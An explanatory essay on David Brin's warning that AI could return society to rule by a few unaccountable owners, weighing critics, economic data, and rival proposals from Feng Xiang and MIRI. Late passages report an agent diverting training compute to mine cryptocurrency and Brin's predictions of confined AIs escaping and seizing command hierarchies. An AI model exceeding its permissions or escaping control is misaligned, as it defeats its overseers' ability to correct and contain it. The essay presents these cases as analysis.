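# David Brin's warning that AI could restore feudalism and oligarchic rule

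## David Brin and what he means by feudalism

David Brin, an American novelist and physicist, argues that artificial intelligence could return humanity to feudalism, by which he means rule by a small owning class. He thinks feudalism is the usual condition of civilised life and that a few countries have partly escaped it over the past 250 years or so. The owners he worries about include corporations, governments and very rich families.

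Brin, born in 1950, is a science fiction writer who trained as a scientist. *AiLIEN MINDS*, a page on his website, lists a first degree in astrophysics from Caltech and a doctorate in physics from the University of California at San Diego. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brin, David* ranks him as the most popular writer of hard science fiction, the branch of the genre closest to real science, to appear in the 1980s. His best-known novels, the Uplift series, are about dolphins and chimpanzees that humans have engineered to be intelligent. In 1998 he published *The Transparent Society*, a nonfiction book about surveillance and freedom. His book on AI, *AIlien Minds*, came out in March 2026. In *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?* (2026), he explained that he published it himself because his regular publishers would have taken six months to a year while the field changed daily.

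### Pyramids and diamonds

In *Political Totemism and the Danger of Metaphors, Part 4*, Brin writes that nearly every complex civilisation since the arrival of metals and farming was shaped like a pyramid, with a few very powerful people directing the labour of obedient masses. In an interview, Lightspeed's *David Brin*, he puts the share at 99 percent of the civilisations that had agriculture. In his account, the ruling caste made sure its children inherited its power, so a peasant's child stayed a peasant and never got to compete fairly with the sons of lords. Clerics preached that this was right, and armed men suppressed anyone who disagreed. Brin (2024), in *Contemplating life*, compares the companies and agencies that own the leading AI systems to lords in castles with warriors at their command.

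Brin also explains why the pattern keeps coming back. In HuffPost's *An Interview with David Brin*, he calls feudalism a "stable attractor state", meaning that societies drift toward it from many different starting points. The men at the top had harems and therefore many descendants, and Brin thinks the temptation to rebuild such hierarchies is now part of human nature. The biological explanation is conjecture, but most of what follows depends only on the weaker claim that people with power tend to use it to keep it.

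Brin argues that social pyramids benefit the people at the top but govern badly. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process*, Brin (2025) reasons that everyone is deluded to some degree, but people mostly have different delusions, so they can often see each other's mistakes while missing their own. Rulers dislike hearing about their mistakes and silence their critics, which leaves nothing to correct them.

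The same reasoning explains why Brin applies the term "feudalism" to regimes that medievalists would not call feudal. He objects to people at the top dictating who works on what, which he calls "guided allocation of resources". In his example, a pharaoh could get a pyramid built by ordering 5,000 men to appear between planting and harvest. That method suits simple projects but works badly for a modern economy, whether the orders come from royal cronies, a communist party or a circle of monopolists. He therefore counts the Soviet *nomenklatura*, the officials whom the party picked to run the state, as another feudal clique.

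Brin contrasts the pyramid with the diamond, a society with a large, prosperous and socially mobile middle class that has real power. Two readers raised useful objections to this image in the comments under Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*. Der Oger pointed out that East Germany had a broad middle with food, housing and jobs, but also a party leadership above it that jailed dissidents. An even spread of goods is evidently not enough, and the middle must also be able to challenge its leaders. John Viril observed that most businesses inside diamond-shaped societies are themselves pyramids. This is compatible with Brin's scheme as long as the businesses compete under rules, but a diamond-shaped society does not guarantee that any one company in it will behave well.

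Brin calls the escape from the pyramid the Enlightenment experiment, the roughly 250 years in which some societies divided power and made their elites compete. He credits Adam Smith and the American founders, with Pericles of Athens as a distant forerunner. He thinks written constitutions were not enough. In "The Challenge of an Open Society," the first chapter of *The Transparent Society*, he notes that nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the American checks and balances early in the nineteenth century, but none stayed consistently free. He attributes the difference to a popular habit of suspecting authority, which North Americans kept up in stories and songs and later in almost every Hollywood film.

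### Rivals who check one another

The experiment works through what Brin calls reciprocal accountability. Powerful parties restrain one another because each can see, criticise and penalise what the others do wrong. *Disputation Arenas*, Brin's 2000 law journal article, listed four "accountability arenas" where this happens: science, democracy, the courts and markets. He hoped the Internet would become a fifth, but by January 2026 he was listing sports as the fifth.

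These arenas are full of selfish people, and Brin does not propose to make them less selfish. Companies want profit, and their rivalry sorts good products from bad ones. Scientists want to be right and to prove their competitors wrong, which improves theories. Rivalry among politicians improves policies in a similar way, though less tidily. In the 2000 article, each arena works in two phases. Rivals first prepare in the safety of a laboratory, party or firm. Then something brings them back together for a contest they cannot easily avoid. Brin thought the early Internet was excellent for preparation but had almost nothing to force a contest, so believers could gather in password-protected groups where nobody proved them wrong.

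A courtroom shows the mechanism most clearly. Each side hires a lawyer, and the two lawyers want opposite outcomes. They prepare in private, where confidentiality lets clients admit damaging facts. They then meet in court, under rules that neither wrote and that a judge enforces. Each presents evidence that the other can challenge, for example by cross-examining a witness or producing a document that contradicts the testimony. A judge or jury chooses between their accounts. The loser pays damages or goes to prison, and a lawyer whom the court catches lying may lose the right to practise.

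Nobody in that sequence has to be especially honest, and the jury doesn't have to be as clever as the lawyers, whom Brin (2024) calls "hypersmart organic predators" in *Artificial Intelligence*. A juror may not know whether a lawyer has misread a contract, but the opposing lawyer does, and gains by pointing out the mistake.

Brin understates the importance of the penalty in his article. He writes at length about preparation and confrontation, but in the online arena he wanted to build, the worst punishment for being wrong was losing people's attention. That is a mild threat to anyone rich enough not to need an audience. Courts are effective because a verdict takes something away, though they work much less well when one side can afford far better lawyers than the other.

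He is firmer about rules. In a seminar summary from the Potomac Institute, a policy research group near Washington, he says that people have only ever had the benefits of competition when it was regulated. His usual example is a sports league, which would collapse without a rulebook. This view separates him from free-market purists. It also means his scheme depends on somebody who can write and enforce the rules. He accepts this, and wrote in January 2026 that some entity must do it or every competitive system quickly dissolves.

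### Watching the watchers

Rivals can penalise only what they can see, and *The Transparent Society* is about who gets to see what. It opens with two imaginary cities that have cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In the first city, only the police see the pictures. In the second, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the room from which officers run the system. A policewoman arresting a teenage shoplifter in the second city is careful about his rights because she knows that strangers are watching.

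Brin claims that these two cities are the only options. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, and he argues that a law against them would mostly bind people who obey laws, while the rich, the police and skilled technicians would keep watching in secret. Citizens therefore stay free by being able to watch the powerful in return, and trying to hide from them will fail. Brin connects this to feudalism by arguing that ruling elites differed in their trappings, but control of information was among their main techniques. He writes that tyrants were most vulnerable when the people below them could see the details of how they ruled.

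Brin likes privacy, admits that he would find either city hard to get used to, and thinks openness can protect privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant seldom stare at one another because anyone who stares is likely to be caught. If there were paper screens between the tables, a peeper could poke a hole and look for as long as he pleased. But if people had to choose between privacy and accountability, Brin would keep accountability, because he thinks it keeps people free and that free people can demand privacy.

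In March 2024 Brin conceded that a conformist majority can use mutual watching to bully minorities and eccentrics, and cited China's social credit system. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, rejects the idea that mutual disclosure protects the weak.

### How well the history holds

Brin's figures are loose. He usually speaks of 6,000 years of feudalism, but he gives 4,000 in his essay on political metaphors, and the 99 percent seems to be a figure of speech rather than a count. In the *Lightspeed* interview he says that people tried an alternative only once. Yet *The Transparent Society* lists several: classical Athens, the Icelandic assembly, some Italian city-states, the Iroquois Confederacy, and perhaps moments of the Roman Republic and the Baghdad caliphate. Most of these were short-lived, which supports him in one way, since that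 is what one would expect if the pyramid is an attractor.

*Henchmen and Oligarchs* (2020), a blog essay, criticizes as simplistic the anthropology behind Brin's claim that "cheating male oligarchs" worked together for millennia to pass power to their sons. The claim that they worked together does look weak, since lords spent much of their time fighting other lords, and Brin himself describes the feudal centuries as titans forever at war. He could drop the collusion without weakening his argument much, because rulers with similar incentives will behave alike without any agreement.

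Historians have a more basic objection to the word. Elizabeth Brown, an American medievalist, argued in *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974) that "feudalism" had become a model into which scholars forced very different societies, and she urged them to abandon it. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), the British medievalist Susan Reynolds checked the textbook picture, in which nobles held land from a lord in return for military service, against the documents. She concluded that the picture owed a great deal to academic lawyers from the twelfth century onward and to the scholars who later relied on them, and that earlier nobles had mostly held their land as something close to full property.

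Neither historian was writing about Brin, and his usage is in some ways further from the Middle Ages than the one they attacked. In textbook feudalism, authority is scattered among powerful people who owe duties to one another. When English barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215, they held a ruler to written terms, a form of reciprocal accountability within a very small group. Pharaonic Egypt and the Soviet Union were centralised and bureaucratic, which is close to the opposite of textbook feudalism, but Brin uses one term for all of them.

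Much of Brin's claim holds if "feudalism" means "unaccountable rule by owners." In many societies, a small class controlled most of the land, answered to nobody beneath it, and usually tried to leave its position to its children. Two adjustments seem necessary. "Owners" has to include people who control wealth without legal title to it, or the definition would exclude the Soviet Union, and "hereditary" has to mean a tendency, since a Soviet minister could not bequeath his ministry. But calling these societies feudal is not evidence that a single known system is poised to return. Whether AI would put a new class of owners beyond challenge depends on present-day companies and states, so evidence from medieval Europe can't settle it.

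### Brin on AI and power, 2018 to 2026

Brin used this vocabulary for AI well before *AIlien Minds*. In July 2018, in a post about proposed laws for robots and algorithms, he wrote that China's Communist elite see themselves as "newer, smarter, wiser pharaohs", and accused most free-market purists of wanting a new cabal of owner-lords. In May 2023 he listed three common assumptions about the form AI would take and called them all recipes for disaster. One was that governments or giant corporations would control the systems they had built, which would make those corporations and "the upper castes vastly powerful".

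In March 2024 Brin warned that new technology could make social pyramids far more oppressive than they had been when rulers had only swords. That August he named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Beijing, the US Department of Defense and Goldman Sachs as the lords in their castles. By May 2025 he was arguing that a government able to stop everyone on Earth from building dangerous AI would need total surveillance, which it could run only with AI.

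In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities* (January 2026), Brin argued that rivalry like that among lawyers, businesses and scientists is the only method that has ever tamed human predators, and he proposed it for AI as well. The reviewer in BIEN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Basic Income (BI)* (2026) read competition between individual AIs as the conclusion of Brin's book. An excerpt from the book, published by Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, presents his bleakest economic scenario, in which people who own no capital become "a new peon caste", doing gig work as the hands of the top AIs or hoping that the newly rich will be generous.

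## How AI could put a few owners in charge

The peon caste is one of several ways Brin thinks AI could restore a ruling class. The common fear in his warnings, which are spread over many posts and a book, is that a few companies, officials or rich people could control advanced AI and use it to escape accountability. He bases some of these warnings on facts about who owns the machines and others on guesses about what billionaires privately want.

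### Castles, cameras and lost jobs

The simplest route is for AIs to keep obeying their owners, which requires no new invention. Brin (2026), in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, writes of AIs working obediently for "three dozen 'castles'", among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, "in a recap of feudalism". Leading AIs serve their owners as analysts, hackers and negotiators, much as warriors served a feudal lord, and an owner can get more of them by buying more computers.

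Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that all would be fine as long as the companies were well-run and Western, had shareholders and could be sued. To Brin, this meant relying on feudal lords to control their warriors for fear of lawsuits. Brin also doubted that governments could regulate systems able to modify themselves within seconds. But he counts courts among the arenas that hold people accountable, so he needs to explain why they would fail here. The most likely reason is that the owner of the best AI would also have the best lawyer.

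The second danger is surveillance by rulers nobody can watch in return. Watching people used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, and used even more informers, to keep track of 16 million. Brin expects AI to sift everything on the Internet and every camera feed, so labour would no longer limit surveillance. He thinks George Orwell never considered what would happen if the proles in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could watch the Party back.

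There is good evidence for part of this. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which responded to civil unrest by buying facial-recognition systems. The purchases quelled unrest, and China has exported the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But these buyers are officials, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a company could rule the same way.

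Brin's worry about jobs is closer to mainstream economics. In the book excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley, he cites a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and others that all the gains from AI may go to the "owners of compute" while everyone else becomes economically irrelevant. He compares this with the early Industrial Revolution, when profits soared and wages stagnated until social reforms and further inventions restored some fairness. He does not think the outcome is fixed. Governments could pay everyone a basic income or give everyone shares in what the machines earn, though shares would work only if people held some capital when the large gains began.

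### Trading firms and longer lives

Brin was worried about Wall Street's software long before chatbots. In *A Transaction Fee Might Save Capital Markets*, he welcomed a September 2011 European proposal to charge about 0.1 percent on each financial trade. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares would pay $10 and hardly notice. A program trading the same $10,000 a thousand times in a day would pay $10,000, which would wipe out a business that relies on tiny profits per trade. Brin called such programs "parasitical" and said, half in jest, that the fee would also protect people from the Terminator.

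In January 2026 Brin wrote that Wall Street was the only community busy giving its AIs basic rules of conduct, and that those rules made them "predatory, amoral, secretive and insatiable". In the book excerpt he calls research funded by "a dozen Wall Street trading houses" the most dangerous secret AI work anywhere. He gives no evidence there for the number of trading houses or for the claim that their research is the most dangerous.

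Trading firms do keep secrets, since a strategy stops making money once rivals know it, and any program designed to maximise profit is in a sense insatiable. It is less clear how this leads to feudalism, since a very profitable trading firm does not govern anyone. Trading firms also compete hard with one another, which Brin would normally count in their favour. His point about secrecy is stronger, because secrecy keeps outsiders from holding the firms to account.

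The most speculative route involves longer life. Brin (2025), in *AI ‘optimists’ who are down on us*, says that many people in technology hope for personal immortality, through AI-driven medicine or by merging with machines. He concedes that such benefits would normally spread to everyone, and that only a caste system could reserve them for an elite. He asserts that this exclusivity is part of the fantasy, but that is a guess about what these people think. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without guessing at motives. If elites stop needing a healthy population, they have less reason to fund research for everybody, and anti-ageing treatments could become available only to a small group. This could have a large political effect, because tyrants who live longer could hold power longer, and few things other than death reliably remove them.

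### The CEO-monarch

In the same post, from October 2025, Brin accuses one wing of Silicon Valley's billionaires of allying with "unabashed proto-feudalists" who now roam the White House. He says they want to replace democracy with a "CEO-monarch" who has absolute power and answers to no one. He insists that he is not exaggerating "in the slightest". His main target is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir.

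The idea of a CEO-monarch comes from Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. In 2007 Yarvin described his ideal state as "a business which owns a country". Shareholders would elect a board, which would hire and fire the managers. In a 2012 talk he said that Americans who wanted to change their government would have to get over their "dictator phobia". Brin is right that Yarvin wants one person in charge, but wrong that this ruler would be completely free from accountability, because he would answer to shareholders. Residents would have no vote, however, so the ruler would answer to nobody below him, which is what Brin means by feudalism.

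Thiel has said less than Brin attributes to him. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, quote his statement from 2009: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." They add that he values monopoly over competition and that he funded Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Thiel was clearly rejecting democracy as a guardian of freedom, but the remedy they attribute to him is exit, meaning places and systems beyond the reach of democratic politics. Funding Yarvin's company also doesn't show that Thiel wants the system of government Yarvin proposes.

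Brin goes much further when he says that Thiel openly yearns for an "opaque oligarchy of CEO-kings", former commissars, petro-princes and heirs. Gane and Burrows quote nothing from Thiel that amounts to that, and Brin's claim is best read as polemic.

Thiel and Brin partly agree about AI. In a 2020 preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book about how the rich could escape the nation-state, Thiel argued that AI centralises power and suits governments, whereas cryptocurrency helps people get away from them. Gane and Burrows point out that he nonetheless backed OpenAI and built Palantir on AI.

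Gane and Burrows say that DOGE, the cost-cutting office set up under President Trump in 2025, put Yarvin's programme into practice. They criticise both men severely, but say they are tracing affinities and do not claim to show that the ideas caused the outcomes. The record supports a narrower charge than Brin's: a few rich and influential men have said they distrust democracy, and at least one of them has put money into AI. Brin himself acknowledges that "certainly not all" of the billionaires have joined the movement.

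### A stage or a lasting order

It is hard to say how high Brin ranks owner capture among the dangers of AI. In March 2026 he posted a reader's conversation with ChatGPT about his book, adding his own notes. ChatGPT wrote that Brin sees centralised power as the real risk, "not intelligence itself". Brin commented "Fair enough", but such a brief agreement with a chatbot's summary is weak evidence of how he ranks the dangers.

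Brin thinks obedient corporate AIs and uncontrolled swarms are more dangerous than a single machine overlord because they are more plausible, according to a review by Anthropic's model Claude that he printed in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026). He called the review accurate as a whole but did not comment on that sentence. In August, in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) called getting AIs to compete under well-defined incentives the "most fundamentally vital issue". Control of AI by a few owners seems to be near the top of his list of concerns, alongside AIs that nobody controls.

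He also doubts that the owners will keep control. In another note on the ChatGPT conversation, he writes that AIs must hold one another accountable "even after the corporations and governments lose control". In May 2026 Brin discussed a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single server with no network connection. He predicted that some AIs confined this way would eventually escape and become "the ancestors of all who follow". By August he was saying that some AIs had already left their companies as "free agents".

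His examples do not show that an AI could survive without an owner. In one, an AI agent affiliated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba diverted computing power from its training to mine cryptocurrency without instruction. This was a real failure of control, but researchers caught it, and the agent was still using its owner's machines.

Together, these posts treat rule by human owners as a stage that the hierarchy itself could outlast. In 2024 Brin predicted that central control in China would evolve "from Politburo-controls-Skynet to Skynet-controls-Politburo", Skynet being the machine overlord of the *Terminator* films. In January 2026 he warned future "AI lords" that they might justify their dominance with the same excuses as earlier ruling classes. Something similar happened in Egypt in 1250, when the Mamluks, the sultans' slave soldiers, took the throne and the peasants remained subject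 to a lord.

Brin does not say in these posts how long owners would control AI, which is a serious gap. If they lose control within a few years, their political views matter mostly for how they shaped their machines' behavior, but if that takes fifty years, whole generations could live under their rule.

### Why rulers needed workers

Carvalho's paper supports the warning better than Brin's talk of harems and attractor states does. Drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Carvalho argues that European elites gave up so much wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, which endangered their lives and stopped their factories. They also profited from workers who were healthy and could read, so they had reason to support public schools and health care. Military strength also required a large and capable population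 to supply soldiers.

AI and robots could remove these reasons. A strike has no force if the factory can run without the strikers. In 1917 the Petrograd garrison changed sides after soldiers were ordered to fire on the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. An army of machines would not change sides, and it would need no conscripts. Surveillance would make protest harder to organise. Pensions and public schools would then depend on the goodwill of people who no longer gained from them. Carvalho applies the same reasoning to universal basic income, the usual answer to mass unemployment, and concludes that elites would have no incentive to provide it.

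Earlier machines did not have this effect because they mostly replaced physical labor. Displaced workers could move to jobs that needed more thought, and owners still depended on them. Carvalho argues that AI competes with people for mental work too, which may leave them no other jobs to move to. His argument also depends on capable robots, since farmhands and soldiers do physical work.

He thinks the result could be harsher than feudalism. A medieval lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many peasants to grow his food and run his estate, and custom bound him to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make household robots, which grow the family's food and make its clothes. The family sells nothing, employs nobody and leaves the state with no transactions to tax.

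This part of the argument does not require a monopoly, because a thousand competing owners would need workers no more than one owner would. This is awkward for Brin, who relies on rivalry to keep elites honest. Carvalho presents the whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and says he is deliberately exploring the worst case.

In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović, 2026), Branko Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, and Nils Gilman examine the people now at the top. Milanović uses the word *homoploutia* for being rich in both wages and capital. By their count, about 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth on all three of salary, income from capital and total income, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans. The American share has risen since the early 1980s. According to the summary published with the Italian version, *La classe dominante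 ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), this forty-year overlap between the best jobs and much of the income from finance is ending.

If that is right, AI threatens the main way people join the owning class. A well-paid lawyer or engineer can save part of a salary and invest it. Without the salary, people would mostly have to inherit capital, and members of Brin's large, mobile middle class could no longer move up by saving.

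Pharaohs and feudal lords needed peasants but conceded very little to them. Workers gained power when they could organise and refuse to work, so being needed was at most one condition among several. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf offer a partial test, because their rulers live largely on oil and depend much less on taxing their citizens. Those citizens have few political rights, but their rulers pay them generously, which suggests that Carvalho is too quick to assume that elites would let everyone else go hungry. The same cases also weaken the case that a basic income would preserve democracy.

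The historian Peter Turchin argues in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* that the masses need leaders from a breakaway part of the elite to make a revolution. AI might produce such leaders by putting ambitious lawyers and programmers out of work. Its owners would then face a more dangerous opposition, at least until machines could suppress it.

Workers have not lost their bargaining power yet, and some have gained from AI. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. US payroll data suggest slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, but studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is the cause. Leigh still expects capital to gain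 most, because automation raises the return to wealth and a few AI providers could collect fees across the economy. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, is more pessimistic about jobs and thinks AI has mostly replaced workers so far, starting with programmers.

### What the figures for 2026 show

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have made more than $3 trillion in future commitments, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. In *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, the commentator Littlejohn puts the five largest technology companies at 27.5 percent of the US stock market's value, up from 16 percent when he first made the comparison.

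Workers' share of US income has fallen. International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Their share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

However, no company has a monopoly on advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers are competing with them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Carvalho fears that AI companies could coerce a firm or a country by cutting off access, but that threat is much weaker when the victim can switch to an open-weight model. Some of the threat remains, because running a powerful model still takes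 a lot of computing power.

Some of the rivals also have financial ties to each other. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from a research group critical of the industry, noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and that Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Carvalho adds that cheap models might only move the profits elsewhere. During the Internet boom, investors expected network equipment makers such as Cisco to win, but the great fortunes went to platforms like Google and Facebook.

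None of these figures measures political power. Companies that commit to spending may not earn the money back, and the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than they bring in. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović points out that total profits could rise while the rate of profit fell. If profits grew from 10 to 15 while the capital behind them grew from 100 to 200, the return would drop from 10 percent to 7.5 percent. He also considers whether oligarchs might fight one another, as rival clans did in Russia after communism.

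The wage share is also a poor measure of capture. It fell for decades before chatbots, and Carvalho attributes much of that decline to offshoring and an assault on unions. It measures how much income goes to pay, but not who receives the rest. The recipients include small proprietors and pension funds as well as billionaires, and some people who lose wages may also receive more in dividends.

Political capture means that owners can get the rules they want and avoid penalties when they break them. Evidence for it would include legal exemptions for AI companies, or public agencies that could no longer function without a particular supplier. Carvalho saw early signs in two events of January 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office, and the next day OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion infrastructure venture at the White House.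 Gane and Burrows point to Palantir's contracts with Britain's health service, reported to be worth up to £500 million, and with US immigration enforcement. These contracts are tiny beside $3 trillion, but they bear more directly on Brin's fear, because a government will find it hard to punish a supplier it cannot replace.

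## Central control or competing AIs

One possible way to stop private owners from using AI to put themselves beyond challenge is to take it away from them. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for this in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, published in the Washington Post in 2018. His fear is much like Brin's. If markets control AI, he expects a few "data billionaires" to own the robots that do the work and to collect rent on the intellectual property behind them, while most people have no jobs. He expects the owners to tell the unemployed that a company's duty is to its shareholders. He does not expect Western courts to help, because he thinks they protect private property above all else.

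His remedy is for the state to own the core AI platforms and use the proceeds to support everyone, freeing people from wage labour, which he regards as drudgery. He thinks China is already closer to this than the West because the state monitors large private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which do not consider themselves beyond its control.

Feng also thinks AI could fix the main weakness of planned economies. In a market, producers learn what people want from prices. If shoppers want more refrigerators than the shops hold, the price rises and factories make more. Soviet planners had no such signal and often guessed wrong. Feng expects AI to do the job of prices by processing enormous amounts of economic data and correcting itself as results come in.

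He also compares advanced AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons, which he thinks only a strong and stable state can keep safe. He warns that companies' robots could fight over markets as disastrously as empires once fought each other.

### The safety case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, make a much more developed safety case that does not depend on who gets rich. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes the central claim of their 2025 book, that a superintelligence built anywhere with roughly today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They argue that nobody knows how to make one pursue what is good for people. If they are right, competition makes things worse, because a single reckless company could cause the disaster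 however careful the others are, and each company has a reason to hurry in case another gets there first.

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a draft treaty to stop this race. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries later. Signatories would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. The treaty focuses on chips because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities.

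Feng wants a state to build and own powerful AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on their book's website, they reject even a single international project, arguing that cooperation would not make it safe, just as alchemists who pool their efforts still cannot turn lead into gold. MIRI's draft treaty also uses rivalry in a way that Brin might recognise. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the larger training runs that the treaty still allowed, and each country's intelligence agencies would keep checking on the other.

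### Brin's reply to Feng

Brin (2018), in *Central Control over AI... and everything else*, calls Feng's essay cogent but "ultimately wrongheaded", though he accepts most of its diagnosis. He expects each business cycle to leave fewer owners with more, unless there are reforms like those of the two Roosevelts, who restrained monopolies and spread wealth. He agrees that automation could leave hundreds of millions of workers without bargaining power, and that AI itself could be dangerous. He also writes that feudal rule by owners is, in its final stage, "inarguably worse" than Confucian paternalism.

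However, Brin considers a party hierarchy and an owner oligarchy to be the same pyramid, differing only in "vocabulary and incantations". This is hard to reconcile with his remark that one of them is worse. He is right that in both cases the people at the bottom cannot remove the people at the top. Feng could reply that a socialist party at least promises to provide for everyone, but that promise means little if people cannot punish anyone for breaking it.

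Brin writes that Soviet planners did well with steel, dams and railways in the 1930s, but by the 1950s could not produce a refrigerator that anyone wanted. Japan's trade ministry and its allied business groups got past what Brin calls a wall, but hit another when the economy moved beyond manufacturing. He describes China's achievements as epic, and thinks its leaders hope AI will get them past the next wall. He doubts that it will, because a computer model is only as good as the information that goes into it. If a factory manager is afraid to admit that he missed his quota, even a brilliant AI will plan next year's output from a false number.

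Alfred Differ, a regular commenter on Brin's blog, added an older objection from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. People often don't know what they want until they have to choose between things that have prices, so without markets much of the data a planner needs would never exist. Differ suspected that an AI could plan for people only by making them simpler. China's record cannot settle the question, because its leading AI models come from companies that compete under party supervision. In January 2026 Brin thought it was too early to judge this mix of party rule and competition.

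Brin also objects that advanced AI would make the party's elite impossible to question, in his words "a Big Brother that no Orwell could ever have imagined". Once the AI was much cleverer than its masters, he adds, it could take over the hierarchy from the top. Officials in a single chain of command obey orders from above, so an AI that drafted the leaders' orders, or chose what the leaders read, could direct everyone below them. If power were divided, the AI would have to take over each centre of power separately, against rivals with a reason to resist.

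Brin overstates his case when he asks whether any other outcome is "even remotely possible". A government could own powerful AI but keep it out of its command structure. In a divided society, an AI might still reach everybody through software that all the rivals used. The objection also doesn't apply to MIRI's treaty as long as the treaty works, since nobody would have an AI of that kind.

### How much of this applies to regulators

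Feng was defending a one-party state. Brin's charge that the party is just another pyramid mostly doesn't apply to a democratic government that regulates AI companies without owning them, because voters can remove the legislators, companies can sue the regulator, and newspapers can publish its mistakes. These critics would also help correct the false information that ruins central plans. These checks weaken if the companies capture the regulator, but the danger then comes from the companies' owners again.

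Brin's fear of an unquestionable elite partly applies. Officials who tested every new model in secret would know far more than the public. If the government also kept the most capable models for its own agencies, the arrangement would resemble his imaginary city where only the police can see through the cameras.

Elections do not remove the danger of a takeover from the top. An elected government would create a single chain of command by putting all its best AI into one national project, but not by having a regulator inspect several rival companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives Brin some support. It compares a private company, a government-led project and an international consortium, and concludes that the company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it. The same reasoning counts against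 Brin's fear of corporate owners, at least while the government is willing to use its power over them.

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 Wired essay, Brin also doubts that regulation can work by itself. Legislatures need public attention and agreement before they act, and agencies then need time to carry out the law, while AIs adapt much faster. Countries and companies that see an advantage in ignoring the rules may also opt out. This objection is stronger against democracies than against Feng's party-state, because a ruling party can at least act without waiting for agreement.

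### Castles, blobs and Skynet

Brin thinks the argument between owners and governments leaves out a better possibility. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a 2024 forum in Reason magazine that also included Robin Hanson and Mike Godwin, among others, he describes three "formats" that he says AI experts take for granted. In the first, companies and governments keep control of AI, as if from castles. In the second, shapeless AIs spread across networks like an invasive species. In the third, a single AI, Skynet, has the power of an absolute monarch.

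Brin thinks blobs would copy themselves and mutate until nobody controlled them, and would be hard to penalise because they would have no fixed identity. Skynet would have no rival able to correct it.

In August 2024 Brin arranged the list differently, giving a separate place to "the king", meaning government regulation, and treating Skynet as something the blobs might merge into. He was criticising Eric Schmidt, who had praised Western safety institutes, but he put Chinese proposals for party control under the same heading. That grouping is too hasty, because a safety institute tests models that other people own, whereas Feng's state would own them. Most of Brin's objections to Feng depend on that difference. Brin also counted Beijing and the US Defense Department among the lords in their castles, so a government can appear in the list as both an owner and a regulator.

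Brin offers little evidence that nearly all experts think this way, citing mostly remarks by prominent people such as Schmidt. None of the formats covers the option of not building the most dangerous AI, which Brin rejects because a ban would require surveillance.

MIRI's treaty partly answers this worry, because inspectors would watch large groups of chips and leave most household computers alone. But MIRI accepts that better algorithms and hardware will let people train dangerous AIs with less computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some research. Enforcing this would mean watching researchers, which is closer to what Brin fears.

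### Names, homes and rewards

Brin proposes a fourth format, which he calls individuation. In the Wired essay, he argues for dividing AI into separate entities of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity, which he calls a "true name" after a story by the novelist Vernor Vinge. An AI with a lasting name can build up a reputation, which gives it something to lose.

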